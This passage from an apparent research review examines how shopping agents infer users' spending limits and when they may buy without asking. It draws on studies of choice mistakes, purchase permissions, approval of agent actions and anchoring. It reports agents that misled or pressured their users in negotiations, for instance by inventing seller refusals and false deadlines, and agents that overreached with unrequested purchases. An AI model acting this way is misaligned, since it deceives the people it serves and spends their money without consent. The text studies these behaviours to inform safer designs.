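Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, measured endorsement separately from behaviour. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, using coloured circles in place of lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, for instance, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make choices for them or to choose for themselves. Accepting a rule was a small standing authorization, because people knew that the rule might determine what they were paid but not which lotteries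 it would apply to.

People accepted the rules about 85% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the example above, to check that people weren't just accepting any rule they were offered. People accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that saw only their choices could not have told who endorsed the rule.

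Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and explained what they would have chosen by following the rule. People could change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was. A shorter online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence axiom and its opposite.

| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
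|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining few per cent made some other change. When someone changes a choice to fit her rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the original choice as a mistake by her own standards. By that definition, nearly half the conflicts involved mistaken choices, and an agent that copied those choices would have served these people badly.

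The online results weaken this reading for the independence axiom. People changed their choices to fit the opposite of the axiom as often as to fit the axiom itself. The opposite was designed to be unappealing, so some of the changes probably reflect confusion or deference rather than endorsement.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared each rule with its opposite. People were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule that someone who picks a lottery from three should still pick it when one of the others is withdrawn. Bayle and colleagues then tested this second rule on 451 new participants. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it changed, on average, 21% of the choices that broke it, compared with 7% for its opposite.

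It is also hard to tell why a person leaves a conflict unresolved. They may value both the rule and the exception, or they may be tired of answering questions. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

### Rules that people reject on reflection

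The dispute over the independence axiom is much older than these experiments. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed a choice that broke it. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against their choices in problems like Allais's, and few changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and no real money, but Bayle and colleagues point to two recent, much larger studies that also found that people stick to choices that break the axiom.

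People can have reasons for breaking even a rule that looks obvious. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two lotteries decided by the same random draw. Both offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second only a 38% chance, so the first seems plainly better. But in one draw out of five, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who hates to miss out might knowingly choose the second.

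Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to give people more opportunity to act on such reasons. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the genuine ones look better by comparison, and used lotteries where people might have a reason to break the rules. They also let everyone review all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule they had accepted. They didn't test independence. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were knowing violations, where people kept their choices and rejected the rule, and about 30% were mistakes that people corrected. Knowing violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, the exception being the rule that the €9 example breaks.

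An agent therefore can't assume that an inconsistent choice is an error, or that the user would want it to apply a tidy rule on her behalf. It can show her the conflict. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) surveyed people about hypothetical decisions, showed them their inconsistent choices, and let them reconsider.

A shopping agent could tell its user that she refused a pair at $140 on a calm day and bought one at $150 in a sale, and ask whether she would change either decision. If she says the sale purchase was a mistake, the agent gains evidence of what she endorses that her record couldn't provide. If she stands by both, she may really want different limits on different occasions. As Bernheim and Rangel would object, her answer is also a choice made under particular conditions, but she gives it while considering both earlier decisions.

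### Preferences that form during the search

All these experiments assume that people know enough about the options to prefer one, but shoppers often don't. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where it is safe to walk. Asking her what depth she wants is useless until someone explains it.

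Saracay and colleagues divide a product's features into three kinds according to what a buyer needs before she can form a preference:

- **Search features**, such as size, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples, because the buyer knows what she likes only when she sees it.
- **Credence features** need an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

In a small study, 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could answer every question without help. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. However, any answer in words counted as a preference, so some people may have written something just to finish the task.

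Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper is looking for an item that a real person bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the shopper picks one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had a full description of the shopper's preferences. When it had to help the shopper develop those preferences, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas. They asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already made clear.

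Saracay and colleagues gave two of the smaller models each shopper's history of purchases or ratings, but the results were no better, even though the history contained relevant information. The researchers had used it to decide which features each simulated shopper would find easy to judge. More informative conversation did help. When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

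CoShop still simplifies how people form preferences. The target item fixes every preference in advance, so the simulated shopper discovers what she wants rather than deciding it, and she never changes her mind. CoShop also treats price as a feature on which a buyer needs no help. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping test, includes preferences for niche options that a user is unlikely to think of unprompted, but its simulated users also start with a maximum budget that the agent has to find out.

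A real shopper's limit may depend on features she hasn't considered. Suppose she has never used noise-cancelling headphones. After trying a pair on a train, she might be willing to pay $190, or she might decide that they make her ears feel blocked and pay no more than $120. Before she tries them, there may be no limit for the agent to infer. It can at most forecast the limit she would form, which could depend on which headphones it shows her and how it describes them. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help shape what people come to value and endorse. An agent that showed her only pairs costing $250 or more might lead her to think $165 was cheap.

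Asking for confirmation has a similar weakness. If the agent asks whether it may pay $165 for noise cancelling and she says yes, her answer gives it permission but doesn't reveal a limit she already had. The agent would do better to explain the feature and show her pairs with and without it, at several prices, before asking.

She can set some limits without knowing anything about headphones. She may be sure she can't spend more than $170 this month, because she knows her rent and her salary. An agent can ask for that figure at the start and treat it as a ceiling, but it shouldn't take the figure as what any particular pair is worth to her.

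## Where people let an agent buy without asking

A shopper who tells her agent that she can spend up to $170 may still want it to ask before it buys a $165 item that she can't return. Shimizu and colleagues showed people descriptions of possible purchases, asked how far an agent could go in each case without checking, and compared the answers with the behaviour of sixteen language models.

### Fit and permission

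The study is based on two functions. The first, φ(p, u), is how well product p fits user u, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, π(p, e, u), is the furthest an agent may go towards buying the product without asking. The extra term, e, is what the agent knows about the offer, such as the return policy and whether reviews address the user's concerns.

Shimizu and colleagues argue that a high φ (fit with the user's tastes) does not imply a high π (permission to buy without asking). In their example, an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. The shoes suit her taste, but she may still want the agent to ask first because the sale may be final or the page may not show how wide they are. Fit can still affect permission, since people may be less willing to let an agent buy something they would probably dislike.

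The study assumes that the agent is technically able to pay. It offers three levels of permission: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. Earlier research on app permissions mostly offered only allow and deny, which gives no suitable option to a user who likes an offer but wants to approve the purchase first.

### Changing one detail at a time

Each case began with a concern from a real review. For fashion, the researchers looked for Amazon customers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases. For hotels, they used complaints from Booking.com reviews, such as noise and uncomfortable beds. They constructed the rest of each case, partly with a language model, and presented the case on a card showing the shopper's history, her request and the terms of the offer.

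Every detail in the base case favours buying. Most of the other cases change one detail and keep the product and the request the same, so that any difference in the answers is due to that detail.

| Detail | Base case | Changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | Resolves the shopper's concern | Reviews disagree, or there is no information |
| Reversibility | Returnable within 30 days | Final sale |
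| Price | 60% of the shopper's limit | 12%, 35% or 90% of the limit |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
| Fit | Good match for her taste | Poor match |

Two of the cases test whether people and models can tell a bargain from a likely scam. In both, the price is 12% of the limit. In one, the regular seller explains that it is an end-of-season clearance, and in the other, a new seller with no ratings gives no reason. Other cases combine two problems, such as a final sale with no product evidence. The 270 cases consist of 18 versions for each of ten fashion shoppers and five hotel guests.

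### What the annotators allowed

Fifteen annotators played the part of the shopper and chose the most they would let their agent do without asking. One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, for 1,110 labels in total. The guidelines warned equally against being too timid and too reckless.

| Case | Don't buy | Confirm first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
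| Poor match for her taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained low price, unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

Even in the base case, where the item cost only 60% of the price limit on the card, annotators withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels. They rejected the purchase in four of those and asked for confirmation in the other 33. They were mostly happy with the item but wanted to approve it first. Shimizu and colleagues call the limit an "auto-purchase ceiling", but a price below it was usually not enough for these annotators to permit automatic purchase.

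Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a sale was final, two annotators gave the same answer 71% of the time, usually "confirm first". When the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they agreed only 34% of the time, about what random guessing among three answers would produce. A single rule for everyone would therefore work better for final sales than for questions of taste.

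The annotators came from the researchers' own professional and academic network. Two of them co-wrote the paper and supplied 30% of the labels, though both finished labelling before they saw any results. Without their labels, annotators still chose not to let the agent buy automatically in 25 of 45 base-case labels, so the result does not depend on those two. But the annotators were judging purchases for someone else's profile, and no real money was spent. Someone spending her own money might be more cautious, or she might tire of confirming purchases after a week.

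### The survey of 25,590 people

Shimizu and colleagues compare their base-case result with the survey of 25,590 people, which they cite through a news article. The original is a report by the consulting firm Accenture, Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, based on an online survey in 16 countries in January 2026. It distinguishes three levels of delegation:

- **Task execution**, which 74% would accept, means that the agent carries out specific instructions, such as returning a pair of shoes or reordering a product.
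- **Delegated decisions**, which 32% would accept, means that the agent chooses within a budget and the user approves the choice before payment.
- **Autonomous purchasing**, which 9% would accept, means that the agent chooses and pays "within defined boundaries".

The report's example of autonomous purchasing is an agent that shops for groceries but must stick to $200 a week. So even the 9% who accepted autonomous purchasing were agreeing to a standing authorization with limits. The survey doesn't show how many people would let an agent work out the limits for itself.

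A smaller survey by the research firm Gartner (2026) had a similar result. Of 322 American consumers surveyed in January 2026, no more than 11% said they would let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies.

The annotators were far more permissive, allowing automatic purchase in 41% of their base-case labels, possibly because they saw a particular offer with good terms, whereas the surveys asked about a type of purchase in general. The annotators also allowed it more often for hotels (50% of cases) than for fashion (25%), but in Wright and colleagues' survey slightly fewer people would accept it for travel (7.0%) than for beauty, fashion and electronics (8.1%). Someone's general attitude towards a category may not reliably predict what they would allow for a specific offer.

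### Models that bought on weak evidence

The sixteen models saw similar cards and chose an action, such as recommending the item, buying it or asking the user a question. In the main test, the researchers told them that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want messages unless truly necessary. When the researchers asked only for a suggestion, the models stopped at a recommendation, so the results apply to agents told to buy.

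The researchers also tried five versions of the user's standing instruction. The strictest told the agent to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive told it not to bother checking. Under the strictest version, every model held back when product evidence was missing or conflicting. Under the most permissive, the models held back in about 60% of such cases on average. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did.

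The models also had to label the evidence as missing, conflicting or sufficient. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had labeled the evidence missing or conflicting. Reading product pages more accurately would not prevent these purchases, because the models had already identified the problem.

A user who says "don't bother checking with me" has arguably accepted this risk. The human labels don't show whether that is so, because the annotators judged each case only once rather than under each version of the instruction. Some might have allowed more after giving such an instruction themselves.

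Under the main instructions, the models also chose the middle option, asking for confirmation, in only 4% of cases, although half of the human labels called for it. The more careful models tended to err by declining purchases that the annotators would have allowed.

Shimizu and colleagues tested a simple remedy: a second, cheaper model checks each proposed purchase, and if the product information doesn't resolve the shopper's concern, the system asks her to confirm. The check stopped all the purchases on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the system asked for confirmation 181 times, whereas asking before every purchase would have taken 657 requests. The second model had an easy task, however, because the researchers had written the gaps in the evidence into the cards.

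### When the ceiling itself is a guess

Price had almost no effect on whether the models bought until it crossed the user's limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, they bought the otherwise favourable item in 91% to 99% of cases, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. When the researchers set the price at 120% of the limit in a follow-up test, the purchase rate fell to 0.4%, and even the models that had always bought below the limit stopped.

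Price mattered more when the user told the agent to check whenever it was unsure. Under that instruction, purchases of fashion items fell from 72% at the lowest price to 49% at the highest price below the limit.

Models can also respect a limit while bargaining. In *TERMS-Bench*, thirteen models negotiated with a reservation price in their instructions. None broke a basic rule, such as the ban on accepting a deal worse than that price, in more than about 2% of negotiations. Limits are harder to respect when the agent has to work out the total cost. In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to assemble baskets of several products with coupons and delivery fees. The best of 22 configurations met the budget in 87% of tasks, though some budgets were target ranges, which a basket could miss by costing too little. The models in the permission study didn't have to do this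 calculation because the cards showed how the price compared with the limit.

The near-complete stop above the limit is reassuring if the user set the limit, but not if the agent inferred it. Suppose software estimates the headphone shopper's limit and writes it on the card. If the estimate is $190, the seller's $165 is 87% of the limit, within the range where the models bought more than nine times in ten under permissive instructions. If the estimate is $130, the same price is 127% of the limit and the models would almost certainly stop, so the estimate alone would decide the purchase. The study didn't test this situation, but a model given only a figure has no information about whether the shopper approved it.

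An agent that knows a shopper's limit is somewhere between $130 and $190 should become more cautious as the price rises through that range. The models don't become gradually more cautious below the figure on the card, so a designer would have to add that behaviour. One way is to enter the lower figure and have the agent ask the shopper about anything above it. Another is to record whether the shopper has approved the limit and block any purchase that depends on an unapproved one. Ordinary software can enforce that rule without relying on a language model's judgement.

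Inferring too high a spending limit may do more harm than just making the agent settle early. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents a budget 20% above the retail price, some of the weaker models revealed the budget to the seller and then paid more than the listed price. Those agents stayed within their budgets, so checking only the limit would not have caught the mistake.

### Learning one person's line

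Because the annotators disagreed, Shimizu and colleagues tried to learn each person's line separately. They used logistic regression, a standard method that converts the features of a case into a probability:

P(buy automatically) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the case has a certain feature, such as a final sale, and 0 if it doesn't. Each b is how much that feature raises or lowers the person's score. If someone's score is 1 in the base case and a final sale subtracts 3, the chance that she would allow automatic purchase drops from 73% to 12%. Someone else might barely react to final sales but care a lot about price.

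With 30 to 40 of a person's own labels, the method predicted whether she would allow automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 0.79. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. Predictions based on other people's labels were much less accurate.

Choosing the best model and instruction for each annotator was less accurate than using a formula based mainly on the annotator's own labels. The best of the 80 combinations of sixteen models and five instructions gave an average accuracy of 72%, while the formula reached 82%. A more cautious instruction makes an agent buy less often overall, but it can't reproduce differences between people, such as one person's tolerance for final sales and another's for high prices.

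These accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline, because most labels withheld automatic purchase. Always guessing each annotator's most common answer would have been right 68% of the time. Accuracy also gives equal weight to buying without permission and asking unnecessarily. The version that best balanced these errors was right about 65% of the time when it marked a case for automatic purchase, so an agent that followed it would lack permission for about 35% of its automatic purchases. That error rate may be tolerable for returnable items such as socks, but not for a nonrefundable hotel room.

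It's also unclear how stable these personal lines are, because the study didn't have people judge the same cases again later. Each person's answers could be predicted from their other answers, so they weren't purely random, but the pattern could reflect the person's mood that day. If the headphone shopper labelled 40 cards at midnight, the method might accurately learn a line that she would draw differently at another time.

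The learned line also failed to transfer between fashion and hotels. A formula trained on one category predicted which of the three answers the annotator would give 83% to 91% of the time within that category, but only 31% to 32% of the time in the other, no better than random guessing. This test used only one annotator, an author who had judged every case, so it shows that a line can fail to transfer but not how often that happens. A shopping agent that has learned its user's line from clothes should still not assume that the same line applies to headphones.

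Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people which information an imaginary assistant could share with other services. Their system correctly predicted 67% of decisions without any history from the person. Adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests raised this by about 11 points, and the final version reached 85%. But people often allowed the assistant to share information that it didn't need for the task. A system that learns from such decisions will repeat the oversharing, and this will count as a correct prediction.

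Wu and colleagues also found that people were more consistent in some areas than in others. For both entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of people either allowed everything or refused everything, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Buying may therefore be one of the harder areas for learning a user's permissions from a few examples.

### Giving the model a written policy

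Shimizu and colleagues also turned each annotator's formula into a short list of rules, such as "confirm first when nonreturnable", and added the list to the models' instructions. They then counted how often a model bought automatically in cases where that annotator had withheld permission.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
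| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by an average of 35 percentage points. They asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%. But they also failed to automatically make 36% of permitted purchases, up from 15%.

The improvement shows that models can follow a person's rules much of the time, but not that the rules would work for new purchases, because the researchers tested each person's rules on the same cases they had used to write them. Even with the rules, Qwen3-Next-80B bought in nearly half the cases where the annotator had said no or wanted to confirm first.

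A user can also read a written policy and correct it. She might notice a line that allows automatic purchases whenever stock is low, and remove it. In the experiment, no user reviewed the rules before they went from the formula to the model. People who write their own rules may write quite different ones. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

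### Permission as another inference

Shimizu and colleagues separate permission from preference, but their method infers permission much as a shop infers a customer's taste. As with Sunstein's bookseller, a prediction that the shopper would delegate a purchase doesn't mean that she has delegated it.

When a shopper labels a card "buy automatically", she is deciding what an agent could do, which she wasn't doing when she bought headphones for herself. Her labels are therefore better evidence than her purchases of what she would let an agent buy. The designer doesn't have to assume that because she is willing to buy something, she is willing to let software buy it for her.

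Whether a label also gives an agent permission to buy depends on what the person labelling thinks it will do. The annotators were taking part in a study, so their labels did not authorise any purchases. An app could instead tell its user that her answers to 40 cards will determine when it buys without asking. She would then answer deliberately, knowing the effect. If the agent later met one of those 40 cases and followed her answer, she would have little reason to complain that it had acted without approval.

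Most purchases will not match a card exactly. Suppose she lets the agent buy a returnable pair from a known seller without asking, but wants to confirm a final sale from an unknown one. Her answers don't determine whether the agent should ask about a final sale from a known seller. The formula will predict an answer, but that prediction depends on which features someone chose to include and how they chose to combine them. She has approved a method without seeing all its results, as she would by telling the agent to "pay what I would pay". Showing her the written policy would reduce this problem, because she could approve the rule for final sales directly instead of leaving the agent to derive it from her answers.

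The method also doesn't produce a price limit. Every card stated the limit, so the labels could show how a person feels about spending 90% of it but not what the limit should be. An agent that inferred both the limit and the permission to buy below it would be relying on two guesses the shopper hadn't approved.

The learned line between buying and asking is easier to justify when it makes the agent ask more often. Suppose the shopper has authorised returnable headphones up to $170, but her labels suggest that she usually wants to be asked when reviews disagree about comfort. The agent can ask before buying such a pair, even though she has authorised the purchase. If the prediction is wrong, she has to answer an unnecessary message, or she loses the pair because the offer expires before she replies. If the agent used her labels to go above $170 and the prediction was wrong, she would owe money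 she had never agreed to spend.

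## Whether asking the user protects the user

An agent that is unsure whether it may buy something can always ask the shopper, but asking protects her only if her answer stops the purchases she doesn't want. She may be busy, trusting or half asleep when the question arrives, and its wording can also affect her answer.

### A simulated day of approvals

In August 2026, Yan had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, going beyond anything the user had requested. Two of these spent money, on a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. Others included reading bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

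Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions in advance and sent ten of them, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

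| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Approval of each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules did (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than standing rules, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the work it was supposed to do under all three designs, so approval of each action did not get its better result by refusing everything.

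Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", so agents asked the user to approve most overreach actions. Under the rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of these when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the task required.

The people who saw these requests had already decided against a "never" rule, so they may have been more willing to approve them, but that can't account for the whole difference. Even if every action that a rule settled automatically is counted as a refusal, people approved 133 of 245 overreach actions (54%), compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected and look less closely at the requests they still have to decide, but the study doesn't test this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

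### Approval and endorsement

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, so the 67% in the table is not a rate of mistakes. Yan classified an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the user would welcome it. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people whose rules required asking them first approved it.

More worryingly, people often approved kinds of action they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle eight kinds of action, including buying "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". Under the standing rules, 56 requests about overreach concerned a kind of action for which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

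As with the office workers who switched from fruit to chocolate, the reversal doesn't show which answer the person endorses. A particular lounge pass before a long wait may be more appealing than an abstract "add-on". Or the participant may have clicked through without much thought. People in this group spent about nine seconds on each request, which is long enough to read a sentence but not to think much about whether the request fits a principle they stated earlier.

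So the shopper's approval can give an agent permission to pay $165 without showing that she endorses the price. The agent should record permission and endorsement separately. Otherwise, approvals she hardly considered will push up its estimate of her limit, just as unreturned purchases would.

An agent can check whether asking for approval protects its user. At the end of the simulated day, Yan showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and asked whether each was fine or not what they wanted. A shopping agent could ask its user the same question about a few purchases she had approved a week earlier. If she said one in three was not what she wanted, her approvals would be a poor safeguard, however carefully the agent had asked for them.

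The simulated day was a limited test because nobody's money or private messages were at stake. People paid $10 to finish an 11-minute task also have a reason to keep clicking, and they might take more care with their own bank accounts. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the first, fully randomised sample showed a similar gap of 25 points between that group and the group asked to approve each action.

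The study provides little evidence about approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after too many requests. The group that faced the most requests blocked the most overreach, which suggests that fatigue didn't cause the results. But these people made decisions for about two minutes, and a shopper whose agent has asked her about every small purchase for months may behave quite differently.

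### Consulting the user during a negotiation

Yan's participants judged actions one at a time. In October 2026, Pan and colleagues studied a longer relationship, in which an agent bargains with another agent and can consult its user along the way. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models in seven games, including selling a car, selling a bicycle, and dividing camping supplies.

In the version without a user, the agent received a written description of the user's preferences and bargained alone. In the version with a user, the agent had to learn those preferences by talking to her before the first offer. It could consult her again during the bargaining. When it accepted an offer, the deal became final only if she consented. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

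| The user's part | Change in payout compared with no user | Games in which the agent misled or pressured the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Gives instructions at the start, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% |

Agents with an active user made firmer opening offers in several games and conceded more slowly. They made five offers on average, compared with 2.9 without a user. The gains ranged from 36% when the parties haggled over a single good to 1% for the car, and two games showed no clear gain.

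These gains don't come from knowing the user's preferences better, because an agent with no user to ask received the preferences directly. The simulated users also coached their agents. In one transcript, the user tells the agent to open with a strong proposal and explains which item to concede first and what to keep secret. A shopper who wants headphones may have no such advice to give, so the gain for real people could be smaller.

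Agents also sometimes misled the user when consulting them. Most often, they misreported the state of the negotiation, which happened in 13% of games. One agent, urging its user to accept, said the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, in a game with no time limit. The rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and agents that misled users this way did not get better deals.

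In a further test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the final consent step. The share of games in which the agent misled or pressured its user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and the gain in payout fell only slightly, from 24.0% to 22.5%. These figures alone don't show that dropping the confirmation is better for the user, because an agent that never has to present the deal has less occasion to misdescribe it, and its user has no chance to notice that something is wrong.

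In another transcript, the consent step let the user catch the agent's mistake. The agent told its user that the other side was offering two hats and a ball, when the offer was only the two hats. The user approved. At the consent step, the agent repeated the mistake and blamed the system for the discrepancy, but the software had attached the exact terms of the offer to the consent request. The user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

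This suggests that the agent should consult the headphone shopper twice. She can make most of her contribution to the price before the bargaining starts. The final request lets her give permission and catch errors, but she can catch errors only if the request shows the price and terms from the seller's recorded offer, not from the agent's summary. Pan and colleagues' users also knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them, whereas the shopper may still be working that out when the agent asks.

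### How a suggested figure shapes the answer

The question "May I pay up to $165?" gives the shopper a number before she has named one, which can pull her own estimate towards it. This effect is called anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw could make either answer binding.

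The digits carry no information about the products, but they affected the students' answers for all six products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Nearly all of the students still valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. Their valuations were sensible relative to one another, but the general level was partly arbitrary.

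Ariely and colleagues suggest that when a price falls within the range a buyer might accept, something irrelevant may tip her decision, which she then treats as a precedent. Her later choices are consistent with the first because she remembers it. If the buyer agrees to $165 when the agent asks tonight, $160 may seem reasonable to her next month, and the agent will infer a steady limit that its own question helped create.

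Their second experiment included people who saw no suggested figure. They played an unpleasant sound to 132 participants, so that everyone knew what it was like, and later asked how much money each would want to hear it again. On average, people who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents, those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who saw no figure asked for 44.

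Researchers disagree about how strongly anchors affect what people will pay. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that repeated the 2003 method and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported that it had failed to reproduce the original findings, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new data were consistent with the old. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) observed in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchoring is robust in classic estimation tasks but results for preferences have been inconsistent.

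A replication also casts doubt on *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, which studied products for managing water runoff. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated the experiment and estimated an effect of 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, which rules out the size first reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, however, pooled 2,601 results on judgements of many kinds and found a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weak or absent for numbers that people just happened to see.

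A designer should therefore expect a suggested limit to have some influence, though probably less than the keyboard figures imply. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had more effect when people's minds were occupied and less when the number seemed uninformative. A page break between the number and the question made little or no difference.

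An agent's suggestion will seem informative because it is based on the shopper's own purchases. Part of its influence may be legitimate, since it reminds her of facts she had forgotten. But if the agent inferred $180 from the pair she later returned, the suggestion will also draw her answer towards the wrong figure. Showing the figure on an earlier screen is unlikely to help, so the agent should let her answer before it shows her the figure.

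### A better request for the headphones

Before approaching any seller, the agent asks the shopper for the most she would pay for this pair. It doesn't suggest a figure or mention a crossed-out "usual price". Suppose she says $140.

Then it lists her six earlier decisions and explains its inference: her calm purchases give a limit of $120, while the highest price she ever paid gives $180. She can correct the inference, for example by saying that the $180 pair hurt her ears, and keep her $140 or change it. If it had only asked her to approve $180, she would not have seen that the limit depends on which purchases it counts.

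If the user sets a limit of $140 and the seller's final offer is $165, the agent has to ask her before accepting. The request should say that the offer is $25 above her limit, so that she compares it with her own figure rather than the seller's list price. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should copy the price, the seller's name and the return terms from the offer. The request should include buttons for buying, refusing and continuing to bargain, with none selected in advance. The agent should mention a deadline only if the seller has stated one.

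The user can partly decide when the agent asks her. If an offer arrives at 11.40 p.m. and lasts until noon, the agent can wait until morning, when she is less tired and the sale page is no longer counting down. The agent can also ask her in advance which hours she wants for such requests, so that it doesn't have to judge which of her answers to trust. If an offer ends at midnight and she has ruled out late requests, the agent lets it expire.

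Yan proposes several ways to reduce the number of requests. An app could show people examples of the requests an "ask" rule would send them before they choose it. It could also notice repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. This second idea needs care when applied to purchases. If the shopper has approved five cheap cables without reading the requests, a rule based on those approvals would give the agent standing permission to buy because she wasn't paying attention. The agent should tell her the most it could spend under the new rule and openly ask her to approve that amount, as it did for the headphones.

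Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the assistant goes ahead unless the user stops it. This treats silence as approval, but a user who doesn't respond may not have seen the countdown. A countdown would suit an order the user can cancel for free the next day much better than one they have to post back.

### When a longer conversation helps

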